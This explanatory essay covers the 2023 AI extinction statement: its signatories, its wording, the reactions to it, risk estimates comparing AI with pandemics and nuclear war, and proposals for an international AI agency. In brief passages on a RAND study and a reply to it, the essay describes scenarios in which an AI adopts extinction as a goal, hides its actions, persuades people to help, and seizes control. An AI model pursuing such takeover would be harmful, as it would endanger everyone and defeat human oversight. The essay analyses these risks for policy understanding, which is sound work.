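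The Center first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who had left Google that month. It then reached several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. This order probably helped, because a Google engineer who was nervous about signing could see that Hinton already had. On the available evidence, then, the companies joined a campaign that outsiders had started.

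According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff confirmed every signature by email or personal contact. Pranksters had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute in March by adding false names to the pause letter. To sign the new statement, people had to give a work email address, job title and affiliation, and then answer a verification email. The list was much shorter as a result. Roose counted more than 350 names on the first day, while the pause letter had opened with over 1,100.

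### The Center for AI Safety

Dan Hendrycks founded the Center after finishing a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, published that September, describes it as a San Francisco non-profit with "more than a dozen employees". They researched AI safety, tried to bring more people into the field, and briefed policymakers and the public.

The Center had a lot of money for such a small organisation. Much of it came from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker whose co-chief executive was Holden Karnofsky. The first large grant, in November 2022, was for $5,160,000 (Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*). The Center received another $1,433,000 in February 2023, mainly for a fellowship for philosophers working on AI safety (Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*). A third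 grant, of $4,025,729, came in April, the month before the statement (Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*). Together the grants come to about $10.6 million in six months, more than eight times what MIRI took in during all of 2014.

The first and third grants were for general support, so they do not show that Open Philanthropy paid specifically for the statement, though the work it funded included advocacy. Karnofsky and Dustin Moskovitz both signed the statement. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and his foundation, Good Ventures, paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy made a last "exit grant" of $1,866,559, which it expected to cover about a year of the Center's operations (*Center for AI Safety exit grant October 2023*).

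### What the 22 words mean

"Mitigating" a risk means making it smaller. Signatories did not have to believe the risk could be eliminated, or say how small it must be before developers could go ahead. This allowed Yudkowsky, who wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, to sign the same text as Altman, who wanted licences and gradual releases.

The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" presupposes that such a risk exists. "Extinction" is a narrower term than "existential risk", which OpenAI had used in February. "From AI" is broad enough to cover both a system that escapes control and a terrorist who uses AI to design a disease.

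The phrase includes no estimate of the risk, so people who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and people who put it at 90 per cent could both sign the statement.

The phrase "should be a global priority" is not addressed to anyone in particular, and the word "a" means that reducing the risk could be one priority among many. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out on the day of publication that the sentence left out what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them and who was responsible. The sentence also sets no date for action.

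The most ambiguous word was "alongside". It can mean that extinction from AI is as serious a danger as pandemics and nuclear war, or only that AI deserves similar attention. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed with the second meaning in mind. The headlines surprised him, and two days later *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* explained that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket", as risks worth taking seriously without panic, and thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction", and said he should learn not to sign group statements.

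Schneier's reading is hard to reconcile with the first half of the sentence, but he is a careful reader and he signed it. So the number of signatures is not a count of people who believe that AI could cause extinction, and nobody knows how many others signed for reasons like his. There is less doubt about Altman and Legg, who had said in their own words that AI could end humanity.

The Center's press release went further than its carefully worded sentence. The headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about the size of the danger, whereas the sentence is about how much priority it should get. The release also credited the coalition with "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems. A list of names can show that people are worried, but establishing the risk itself would take arguments, and the sentence contains none.

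The statement's examples don't include climate change, though the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock both signed it. McKibben had some reason to fear that AI would draw attention away from climate change. When Meyer (2023) asked him about this in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, he said he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped people might deal with one of these problems in time.

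### Why company leaders could sign it

Hendrycks left policies out deliberately. He told Roose that the Center had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". The short text was meant to unite experts who were worried about powerful AI but disagreed about the exact danger or the remedy. He also told Fortune that people "might object to small details" in a longer statement.

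A statement with a menu like that could lose most of its signatories even if each of the 30 proposals were widely popular. If an expert had a 95 per cent chance of accepting each proposal, and the 30 decisions were independent, the chance of accepting all of them would be 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21 per cent. Real opinions are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration.

The pause letter called for a halt of at least six months to the largest training runs. If Altman had signed it and OpenAI had then started a larger training run, he would have publicly broken his word. He could sign the extinction statement and keep building new models without contradicting it. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked technical detail. Meyer observed that the 22-word statement had hardly more, but that it did drop the pause. He suspected that this was much of its appeal to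 company leaders, because signing committed them to nothing that would limit their options later.

Hendrycks hoped the statement would inspire "additional thought on policies that could actually reduce these risks". Altman and two colleagues had already published a proposal the week before, calling for cooperation among the leading developers, more technical research, and an international safety organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But few of the other signatories had endorsed that plan, and some would certainly have rejected it.

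How big a step signing was depended on what each leader had said before. The statement was milder than Altman's 2015 blog posts but stronger than his Senate testimony two weeks earlier. Amodei's company had avoided the word "extinction" in its account of the risks in March, and he now signed a statement that used it. Hassabis probably moved furthest. He had raised the danger in private, but the joint texts he had signed in 2015 and 2017 did not mention extinction.

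All of them signed as individuals, with their job titles beside their names. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign as companies, so the statement did not commit them to anything, though a company cannot easily disown a statement that its chief executive has signed.

### Who signed

The best record of the early signatories is a copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) that the Internet Archive captured on 31 May, a day after publication.

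| Group | Some of the signatories on 31 May 2023 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman; Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist; Mira Murati, chief technology officer; John Schulman, co-founder; Jan Leike, who led work on alignment |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis; Shane Legg; Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer; David Silver, a leading researcher on the Go program AlphaGo |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei; Daniela Amodei, president; the co-founders Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown |
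| Microsoft and Google | Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; James Manyika and Marian Rogers Croak of Google |
| Smaller AI companies | Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI; Emad Mostaque of Stability AI; Connor Leahy of Conjecture |
| AI researchers at universities | Geoffrey Hinton; Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell; Dawn Song; Andrew Barto |
| Chinese scientists | Ya-Qin Zhang; Xianyuan Zhan; Yi Zeng |
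| Nuclear arms | Angela Kane, former United Nations disarmament chief; Des Browne, former British defence secretary; Carl Robichaud, who worked on grants to reduce nuclear risk |
| Disease and biology | Stephen Luby, professor of infectious diseases; Kevin Esvelt, biologist |

More than 30 people at Google DeepMind and at least 15 at OpenAI signed the statement in the first two days. Many were ordinary researchers and engineers, who had less to gain from publicity than a chief executive and perhaps more to lose if a manager disapproved. DeepMind's three founders, Legg, Hassabis and Suleyman, all signed, although Suleyman by then ran a competitor. Professors outnumbered company staff by a wide margin and included philosophers such as David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, as well as lawyers, economists and many physicists.

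The researchers who had made the case for extinction risk in the 2000s also signed, including Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI, and Jaan Tallinn and Martin Rees, two founders of the Cambridge centre. The statement was even less demanding than the pause letter, which Yudkowsky had refused to sign, but it proposed no remedy that he could reject as inadequate.

TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk, backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) listed Zhang and Zhan, both of Tsinghua University, and Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, among more than 370 signatories. Though only three, they allowed the Center to present the worry as more than American or British. The Center soon reported signatories from more than two dozen countries, including Russia, India, Pakistan and Brazil.

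Zeng had also signed the pause letter, and he explained his reasons in the Chinese newspaper Global Times on 4 June. *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023) reprints the article. He accepted that a future superintelligence might see humans as ants and compete with them for resources, but he found existing kinds of AI more urgent. He argued that these systems process information without understanding what humans are or what death is, so one of them could threaten human survival without "realizing" it, and people might not notice in time. AI could also worsen existing hatreds between people. Hinton, by contrast, feared systems that would understand people well enough to manipulate them. Both men could sign the statement because it did not describe how extinction would happen.

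Zeng wanted developers to respond first, by solving as many safety problems as they could, and he proposed a global AI safety committee with every country as a member. He raised extinction risk again in a later briefing to the UN Security Council. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the briefing, in which he said that the risk would exist in both the short term and the long term.

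Of the nuclear experts who signed, Kane had led the UN's work on disarmament, and Browne had been the minister responsible for Britain's nuclear weapons. They could judge better than most computer scientists what it takes to make governments treat a danger as a global priority. Their careers gave them no special knowledge of whether AI could kill everyone, so their signatures support the statement's call to make the risk a global priority more than its premise that AI could cause extinction.

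### Who did not sign

Meta was the most conspicuous absence. None of its leaders signed, as the Center pointed out in its press release. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was the only one of the three 2018 Turing Award winners who did not sign; Hinton and Bengio both did.

Musk did not sign, nor did Steve Wozniak, the Apple co-founder who had supported the pause letter. Musk had been calling AI an existential threat since 2014, so disagreement about the danger is probably not why he didn't sign. He was also on good terms with the organiser, Hendrycks, by July 2023, when Hendrycks became safety adviser to Musk's new company, xAI.

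The heads of the two largest companies involved, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company Alphabet, did not sign either. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer did, and so did Hassabis, who reported to Pichai. Nadella and Pichai controlled much of the money and computing power behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they would have had to agree to any serious slowdown.

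### Common knowledge and the "coming-out"

In a short preamble above the sentence, the Center explained that people could find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI. It said the statement was meant to "overcome this obstacle and open up discussion", and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern.

In philosophy and game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Ten researchers in a department might all privately fear that AI could cause extinction, but each believe that the other nine would laugh. Nobody speaks, and each takes the silence as proof that they were right about the others. If one researcher confides in another, only those two learn anything. A public list with all ten names on it changes what each expects from the rest, so the next person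 to raise the subject takes a much smaller risk.

Hendrycks thought the whole field was in roughly this position. He told Roose that even AI researchers believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many people expressed concern in private. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. The term does not fit Altman or Legg, who had already spoken publicly on the subject. It fits Hassabis better, and it fits the many Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees who had never done so.

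After 30 May, a doctoral student who broke the taboo that Krueger had described could point to Hinton and Bengio, and also to Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. The list made it common knowledge that these people had signed the statement but, as Schneier's second thoughts show, not what each of them believed about it.

### The first reactions

Newspapers and broadcasters around the world reported the statement, usually with "extinction" in the headline. DW reported that the Center had timed it to coincide with a meeting in Sweden where American and European officials were expected to discuss AI regulation. Goudarzi, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the statement "yet another warning".

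Some researchers thought the statement did harm. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, compared the story of superintelligent AI to a Hollywood plot. She said it was compelling because it was familiar, "but it is nonetheless false" (quoted in The Herald). Emily Bender, who had objected to the pause letter, wrote that people should worry about the real harm companies were doing in the name of AI rather than about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Meyer was sceptical about extinction. He worried more that AI would slowly damage society, as he thought social media had, and complained that the statement did not cover this.

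Hendrycks answered that regulators could deal with "urgent, ongoing harms" at the same time. In its newsletter the Center gave legal liability as an example of a rule that would serve both purposes. Developers who were liable for the damage their systems caused would have a reason to prevent both copyright infringement and the making of chemical weapons. This is a fair reply to the claim that governments must choose between the two kinds of harm, but a weaker one to Aitken, who thought one of them was imaginary.

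Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters that people would be concerned by reports that AI posed an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear war, and that he wanted to reassure them (STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). He said he had raised AI with other leaders at the recent G7 summit in Japan and would raise it with President Biden the following week. He did not announce a new policy. In March, his government had proposed leaving AI to existing regulators. Sunak had attended the summit and met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei before the statement appeared, so it cannot have been the source of his interest.

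The statement had a clearer effect on what Sunak said later. In a speech on 26 October 2023, he quoted it almost in full (Jersey Evening Post, *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority*, 2023). He said that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk now and that some experts thought it would never happen. But when so many of the biggest developers themselves warned of such risks, he argued, leaders had a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act" (*UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*). He then complained that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety. Sunak may already have wanted to act, but he used the developers' signatures as an argument for checking their work, which they had not explicitly asked for by signing.

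The Center also wrote in its newsletter that the Biden administration was now "striking a different tune", after the White House press secretary had laughed in March at the idea of extinction. Its evidence was a new federal plan for AI research that mentioned existential risk. The statement cannot have caused this, because NITRD (2023), the federal programme that coordinates computing research, dates the plan to 23 May, a week before the statement.

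The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) is weak evidence of a change of mind. The relevant passage is a single paragraph in a long document. It lists existential risk from AGI, "through self-modifying AI or other means", among several long-term risks, including that a system might learn to meet numerical targets without doing the task its developers wanted. It describes these risks as hard to quantify and in need of more research. The plan also combines text from 2016 and 2019 with updates based on a review across government and public comments, a process that is unlikely to have begun after a press briefing at the end of March. The plan does show that some American officials were willing to use the term "existential risk" before the heads of the AI companies jointly signed anything about extinction.

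### The list since 2023

The Center has left the sentence and its preamble as they were, but the list of signatories has changed. A 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* includes Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives. It also has more people with nuclear policy experience, including Allison Macfarlane, who had chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Andy Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. Researchers at the Chinese companies SenseTime and ByteDance had joined the earlier Chinese signatories, who had all worked at universities or research institutes. The list also includes one research scientist at Meta, Felix Juefei Xu, and two co-founders of Musk's xAI, though not Musk himself.

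By January 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* displayed a selection of 50 names. The shorter list doesn't mean that anyone had withdrawn. Many of the job titles were out of date. The page still listed Sutskever as chief scientist of OpenAI, Murati as its chief technology officer, Suleyman as head of Inflection and Mostaque as head of Stability AI, though all four had left those jobs in 2024.

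## Does the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war hold?

The press release for the 2023 extinction statement put the risk from AI on the scale of nuclear war. Bruce Schneier signed the statement thinking it compared only how much attention each danger deserved. Eight days before the statement appeared, OpenAI had suggested that governments could regulate superintelligence much as they regulate nuclear energy. These comparisons concern the size of the risk, its priority and how to govern it, and one can be right while another is wrong. A minister could think AI less dangerous than a pandemic and still put the next million pounds into AI safety, because so few people work on it.

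### How large are the three risks?

Few people have estimated all three risks on the same terms. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, did so in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in ten for AI, one in 30 for an engineered pandemic, one in 1,000 for nuclear war and one in 10,000 for a natural pandemic. His total for all causes was one in six.

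These figures are one person's judgement. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that they only aim "to show the right order of magnitude". If so, the threefold difference between AI and engineered pandemics means little, but the hundredfold difference between AI and nuclear war still matters. Ord was also estimating existential risk, which is broader than extinction.

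From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to a larger group. The 169 participants debated them in teams and wrote out their reasons. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about near-term politics and economics. The rest were experts in fields relevant to existential risk. A catastrophe meant that more than 10 per cent of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Rose Hadshar summarised the results with the institute.

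| Danger | Catastrophe by 2100 (median superforecaster) | Extinction by 2100 (median superforecaster) | Existential catastrophe by 2120 (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The superforecasters' figures for pathogens come from a separate survey conducted after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that discussing the subject at length could spread dangerous information.

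The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but they thought AI was about five times as likely to kill everyone. Dividing their median forecast for extinction by their median for catastrophe suggests that they expected roughly one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes and one in 80 engineered plagues. Altman ranked AI above an engineered virus in 2015 for much the same reason.

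The figures only partly support Hadshar's claim that Ord and the superforecasters agreed on the ratios between the risks. Both ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction or existential catastrophe, but Ord put the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, and the superforecasters put it at only five times. The superforecasters also ranked engineered pathogens below nuclear war, while Ord ranked them well above it.

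The roughly 30 AI experts who answered these questions were far more worried. Their median forecasts for AI were 12 per cent for catastrophe and 3 per cent for extinction, the latter about eight times the superforecasters' figure. The gap was similar for extinction from any cause by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians of 6 per cent for experts and 1 per cent for superforecasters.

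Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only a small part of the disagreement about AI. Forecasters who don't expect AGI this century have little reason to fear it, so the institute afterwards asked participants to assume that it arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the AI experts' median from 2 to 6 per cent, which narrowed the gap from about nine times to six times. Participants also disagreed about whether an AI system could or would kill everyone. Sceptics wrote that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Others answered that it could choose among many methods and might need to succeed only once.

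The tournament's main weakness is that nobody can score a forecast for 2100 until then. The institute instead rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this well gave lower estimates of risk, and the best-scoring fifth of the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088 per cent. Better forecasters may be less worried, or the superforecasters may have scored well because they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts and know each other's views. The tournament also closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

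The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 shorter-range questions to be resolved. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters' accuracy had no clear relation to how much long-term risk they saw. The results are a reason to distrust the superforecasters' timelines, but they don't show which group is right about extinction.

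Surveys of AI researchers have much larger samples. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 2022 and 2023. Each version of the question asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

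| Cause named in the question | Median in 2022 (answers) | Median in 2023 (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% (149) | 5% (1,321) |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% (162) | 10% (661) |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | 5% (655) |

The second row is a reason to be careful when quoting these numbers. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the researchers who answered the narrower question gave a median twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly affected the answers. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how they were asked.

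Only 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, though checks for bias found nothing that would greatly change the results. Respondents know a lot about AI but have no special skill at forecasting. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey by Field, found that many AI experts also know little about the main ideas in AI safety. The AI Impacts extinction questions covered only AI, which is the largest problem for the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. A researcher who answered 5 per cent for AI might have given nuclear war 1 per cent or 20. The 2023 extinction statement came out between the two rounds of the AI Impacts survey and had no visible effect on the typical researcher's estimate.

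Newer estimates vary even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of the first AI Impacts question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent band, roughly ten times the researchers' figure. People who attend an event on existential risk are likely to be worried already, and this audience also answered a slightly different question after two more years of AI progress.

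Metaculus, a public forecasting site, offers a more useful comparison because its users estimate the other risks too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025, since updated) reports that in March 2026 their mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent. AI accounted for about 3 of those 5 percentage points. Metaculus users have a reason to give low estimates, since they could not be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. Still, Ord, the superforecasters and the Metaculus users all rank AI ahead of nuclear war as a cause of extinction. That ranking is better supported than any of the numbers, since Ord's figure for AI is 26 times the superforecasters'.

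### Could AI kill everyone?

The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed more than 100,000 people, and the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe. No AI system has done anything comparable, so the case that AI could cause extinction rests on argument. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, made this objection in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, calling pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". RAND is an American research organisation that helped to develop nuclear strategy during the cold war.

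No plague or war has ever killed everyone, so the claim that one could rests on argument, as the claim about AI does. But researchers can study how often epidemics occur and how many people each one kills, then ask how much worse the next could be. They have no such record for AI. Growiec and Prettner, who think the danger is serious, accept that there are "no historical precedents or even close analogies" from which to estimate it.

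Some writers rely on expert opinion instead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that people should take the warnings seriously because so many leading experts, many of them independent of the industry, signed the 2023 statement. That is a good reason to investigate, but a computer scientist who can judge whether an AI system might escape control has no special knowledge of whether a disease could reach every island.

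In a study published in May 2025, Vermeer's team at RAND examined whether an AI system could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They did not consider whether an AI system would try to cause extinction.

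They thought that even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

Disease was a more plausible cause of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that came close to killing everyone, but an AI system would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce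 each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

In any of these scenarios, an AI system would need to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep running after society collapsed. Vermeer thought this would be immensely hard and could not happen by accident, but wrote that it was "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone one day. The team had expected to find no credible route to extinction, but found two that it could not rule out. Its work also suggests that humanity would probably survive a nuclear war, which weakens the 2023 statement's comparison between nuclear war and extinction from AI.

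In a reply titled *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that a system much smarter than people need not limit itself to three methods that people had thought of. It also argued that RAND had set the bar too high, because a conqueror rarely needs to kill a whole population. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, after which a country of 9 million surrendered. On this argument, an AI system could gain control first and cause extinction later, over any length of time.

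This is a good objection to treating RAND's study as a verdict on existential risk as a whole, but it is less convincing about extinction. The Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded, so the conquest took far more than the deaths in Rotterdam. An AI system in control would still need a reason to kill everyone. The Observatory acknowledged that its scenario was speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it.

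### Which deserves priority?

A larger risk does not always deserve more money. To take invented figures, suppose AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and a pandemic has a 10 per cent chance of killing 100 million. Multiplying probability by deaths gives the expected loss:

- AI: 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million deaths
- Pandemic: 0.10 × 100 million = 10 million deaths

AI comes out eight times as bad, although the pandemic is ten times as likely. This result depends heavily on the 1 per cent chance of extinction, which nobody can measure. If the chance were below 0.125 per cent, the pandemic would be worse. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38 per cent, but the best-scoring fifth of them put it at 0.088 per cent, which would make the pandemic worse.

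The ranking can also change when we compare how much the same sum would reduce each risk. Suppose $1 billion spent on vaccines and monitoring would cut the chance of the pandemic from 10 to 8 per cent. Spending it on AI safety might cut the chance of extinction only from 1 to 0.99 per cent, because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Spending on the pandemic would then save 2 million lives on average, and spending on AI safety 800,000. A breakthrough that made AI safety research three times as effective would reverse the order again.

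The tournament figures allow a similar calculation for nuclear war. If every catastrophe short of extinction kills a tenth of 8 billion people, the superforecasters' medians imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI by 2100 and 37 million from nuclear war. If such catastrophes kill a fifth of humanity instead, the figures are 58 million for AI and 69 million for nuclear war. So even forecasters who thought extinction from AI very unlikely gave estimates that make the two dangers roughly comparable. This supports Schneier's modest reading of the statement. But the calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and a person who counts them will rank extinction far above any disaster from which people could recover.

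The institute also asked participants to divide money and researchers among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. The institute then asked them to divide $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything on catastrophic risks. At the end of the tournament, the superforecasters gave more of this money to nuclear war than to AI. Hadshar suggests that they thought nuclear war deserved more in total but that AI was more neglected, so an extra dollar would be more useful there.

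Growiec and Prettner asked how much a planner acting for all humanity should pay to avoid extinction from AI, given that AI might also make everyone very rich. They found that the planner would pay a great deal even if the risk were low, and might refuse to build the technology if nobody could eliminate the risk. Their model assumes that extra wealth eventually adds little to a person's well-being. If well-being could rise without limit, the gains could outweigh the risk, though the planner would still pay a lot to reduce it. Their findings support spending more on AI safety than the world does now, but they did not compare this with spending on vaccines or arms control.

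### A nuclear agency for AI?

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that it was conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They argued that the world could not simply react to problems as they arose, because of "the possibility of existential risk". They compared AI in this respect with two earlier technologies, nuclear energy and synthetic biology.

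Altman had asked the US Congress for a national licensing agency the week before. He and his colleagues now proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could require audits, inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how developers released them. Companies would first follow some of its likely rules voluntarily, and individual countries would then enforce them. The authority would deal with existential risk and let each country decide questions such as what an AI system may say. Weaker models would not need licences or audits.

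OpenAI's leaders also wanted the top AI developers to coordinate. They suggested that governments could set up a joint project, or that developers could agree to limit how much AI capabilities grew each year. Such a limit would have been a sacrifice for OpenAI, but the company did not offer to adopt one alone.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civil nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. This works partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and fairly easy to detect. Similarly, training the largest AI models takes huge numbers of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, which only a few companies can afford. OpenAI thought that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way".

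But in the same document, OpenAI says that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and that the number of groups trying is "rapidly increasing". If both trends continue, inspectors will have more and smaller projects to find. OpenAI argued against trying to stop superintelligence because this would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. An agency that inspects every project above a threshold has to find the hidden ones, so OpenAI's own proposal would need some of the same surveillance.

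A more basic difference is that a stolen AI model, unlike a stolen warhead, can be copied. Growiec and Prettner point out that digital code can be copied perfectly for free, so a thief could run as many copies of a trained model as the available chips allow. Controls on training would do little about a model that had already leaked. Inspectors can also measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a superintelligent system is safe. OpenAI called the problem of making one safe "an open research question".

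Governments own nuclear weapons and do not sell them to the public. Private companies develop most frontier AI and earn money by getting as many people as possible to use it. A limit on deployment would therefore reduce their revenue, and governments that want economic growth would have a reason to keep the limit weak.

The history of nuclear control is also less encouraging than it may sound. In the Center for AI Safety's press release for the 2023 statement, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the world had "successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war". There has been no nuclear war, and arsenals are much smaller than in the 1980s. But the IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima had shown what nuclear weapons could do, and nine countries now have them. The main treaty let the five that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their arsenals, and inspectors mostly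 check countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would leave out the leading developers, which OpenAI wanted such an agency to supervise.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further than OpenAI by proposing to stop anyone from building superintelligence too early. It argues that avoiding extinction would take coordination among "all relevant companies and governments". No leader would be exempt, but the countries that are ahead would have to give up their lead, which the nuclear powers never did.

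Biology resembles AI more closely than nuclear technology does in some ways. Pathogens copy themselves, and software can do so at almost no cost. The laboratories that study pathogens mostly do useful work. Governments control biology less tightly than nuclear material, and the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors to enforce it.

Hendrycks also drew a lesson from COVID-19. He said that pandemics "were not on the public's radar" before it, and that the world should set up institutions for AI before it was caught off guard in the same way. The public may not have expected a pandemic, but many governments did. Britain had listed pandemic influenza among the gravest threats on its national risk register for more than a decade, yet its hospitals still ran short of protective gowns in the spring of 2020.

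## The dispute over why developers gave these warnings

On the day the 2023 extinction statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. The leaders continued to build AI systems. Lazar and colleagues thought most signatories expected the danger to be some way off, but other critics suspected the company leaders had a different reason for raising it.

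Besides sincere belief, critics proposed three explanations. Each predicts something that an outsider can look for.

| Explanation | Claim | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | The leaders fear what they say they fear | The same warnings in private, and before the speaker had anything to gain |
| Marketing | A product that could end the world sounds powerful | Warnings mainly from firms with something to sell, and more of them as sales matter more |
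| Regulatory capture | Frightened governments write rules that large firms can meet and small ones can't | Firms that ask for strict rules and still support them once a legislature drafts some |
| Distraction | Talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does | Less concern about present harm among people who hear the warnings |

### Marketing

Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who had called the proposed pause "a terrible idea", made the marketing argument in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter, The Batch. He wrote that some entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors, since anything powerful enough to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". A company that frightens people about AI can also present its own product as the safe one.

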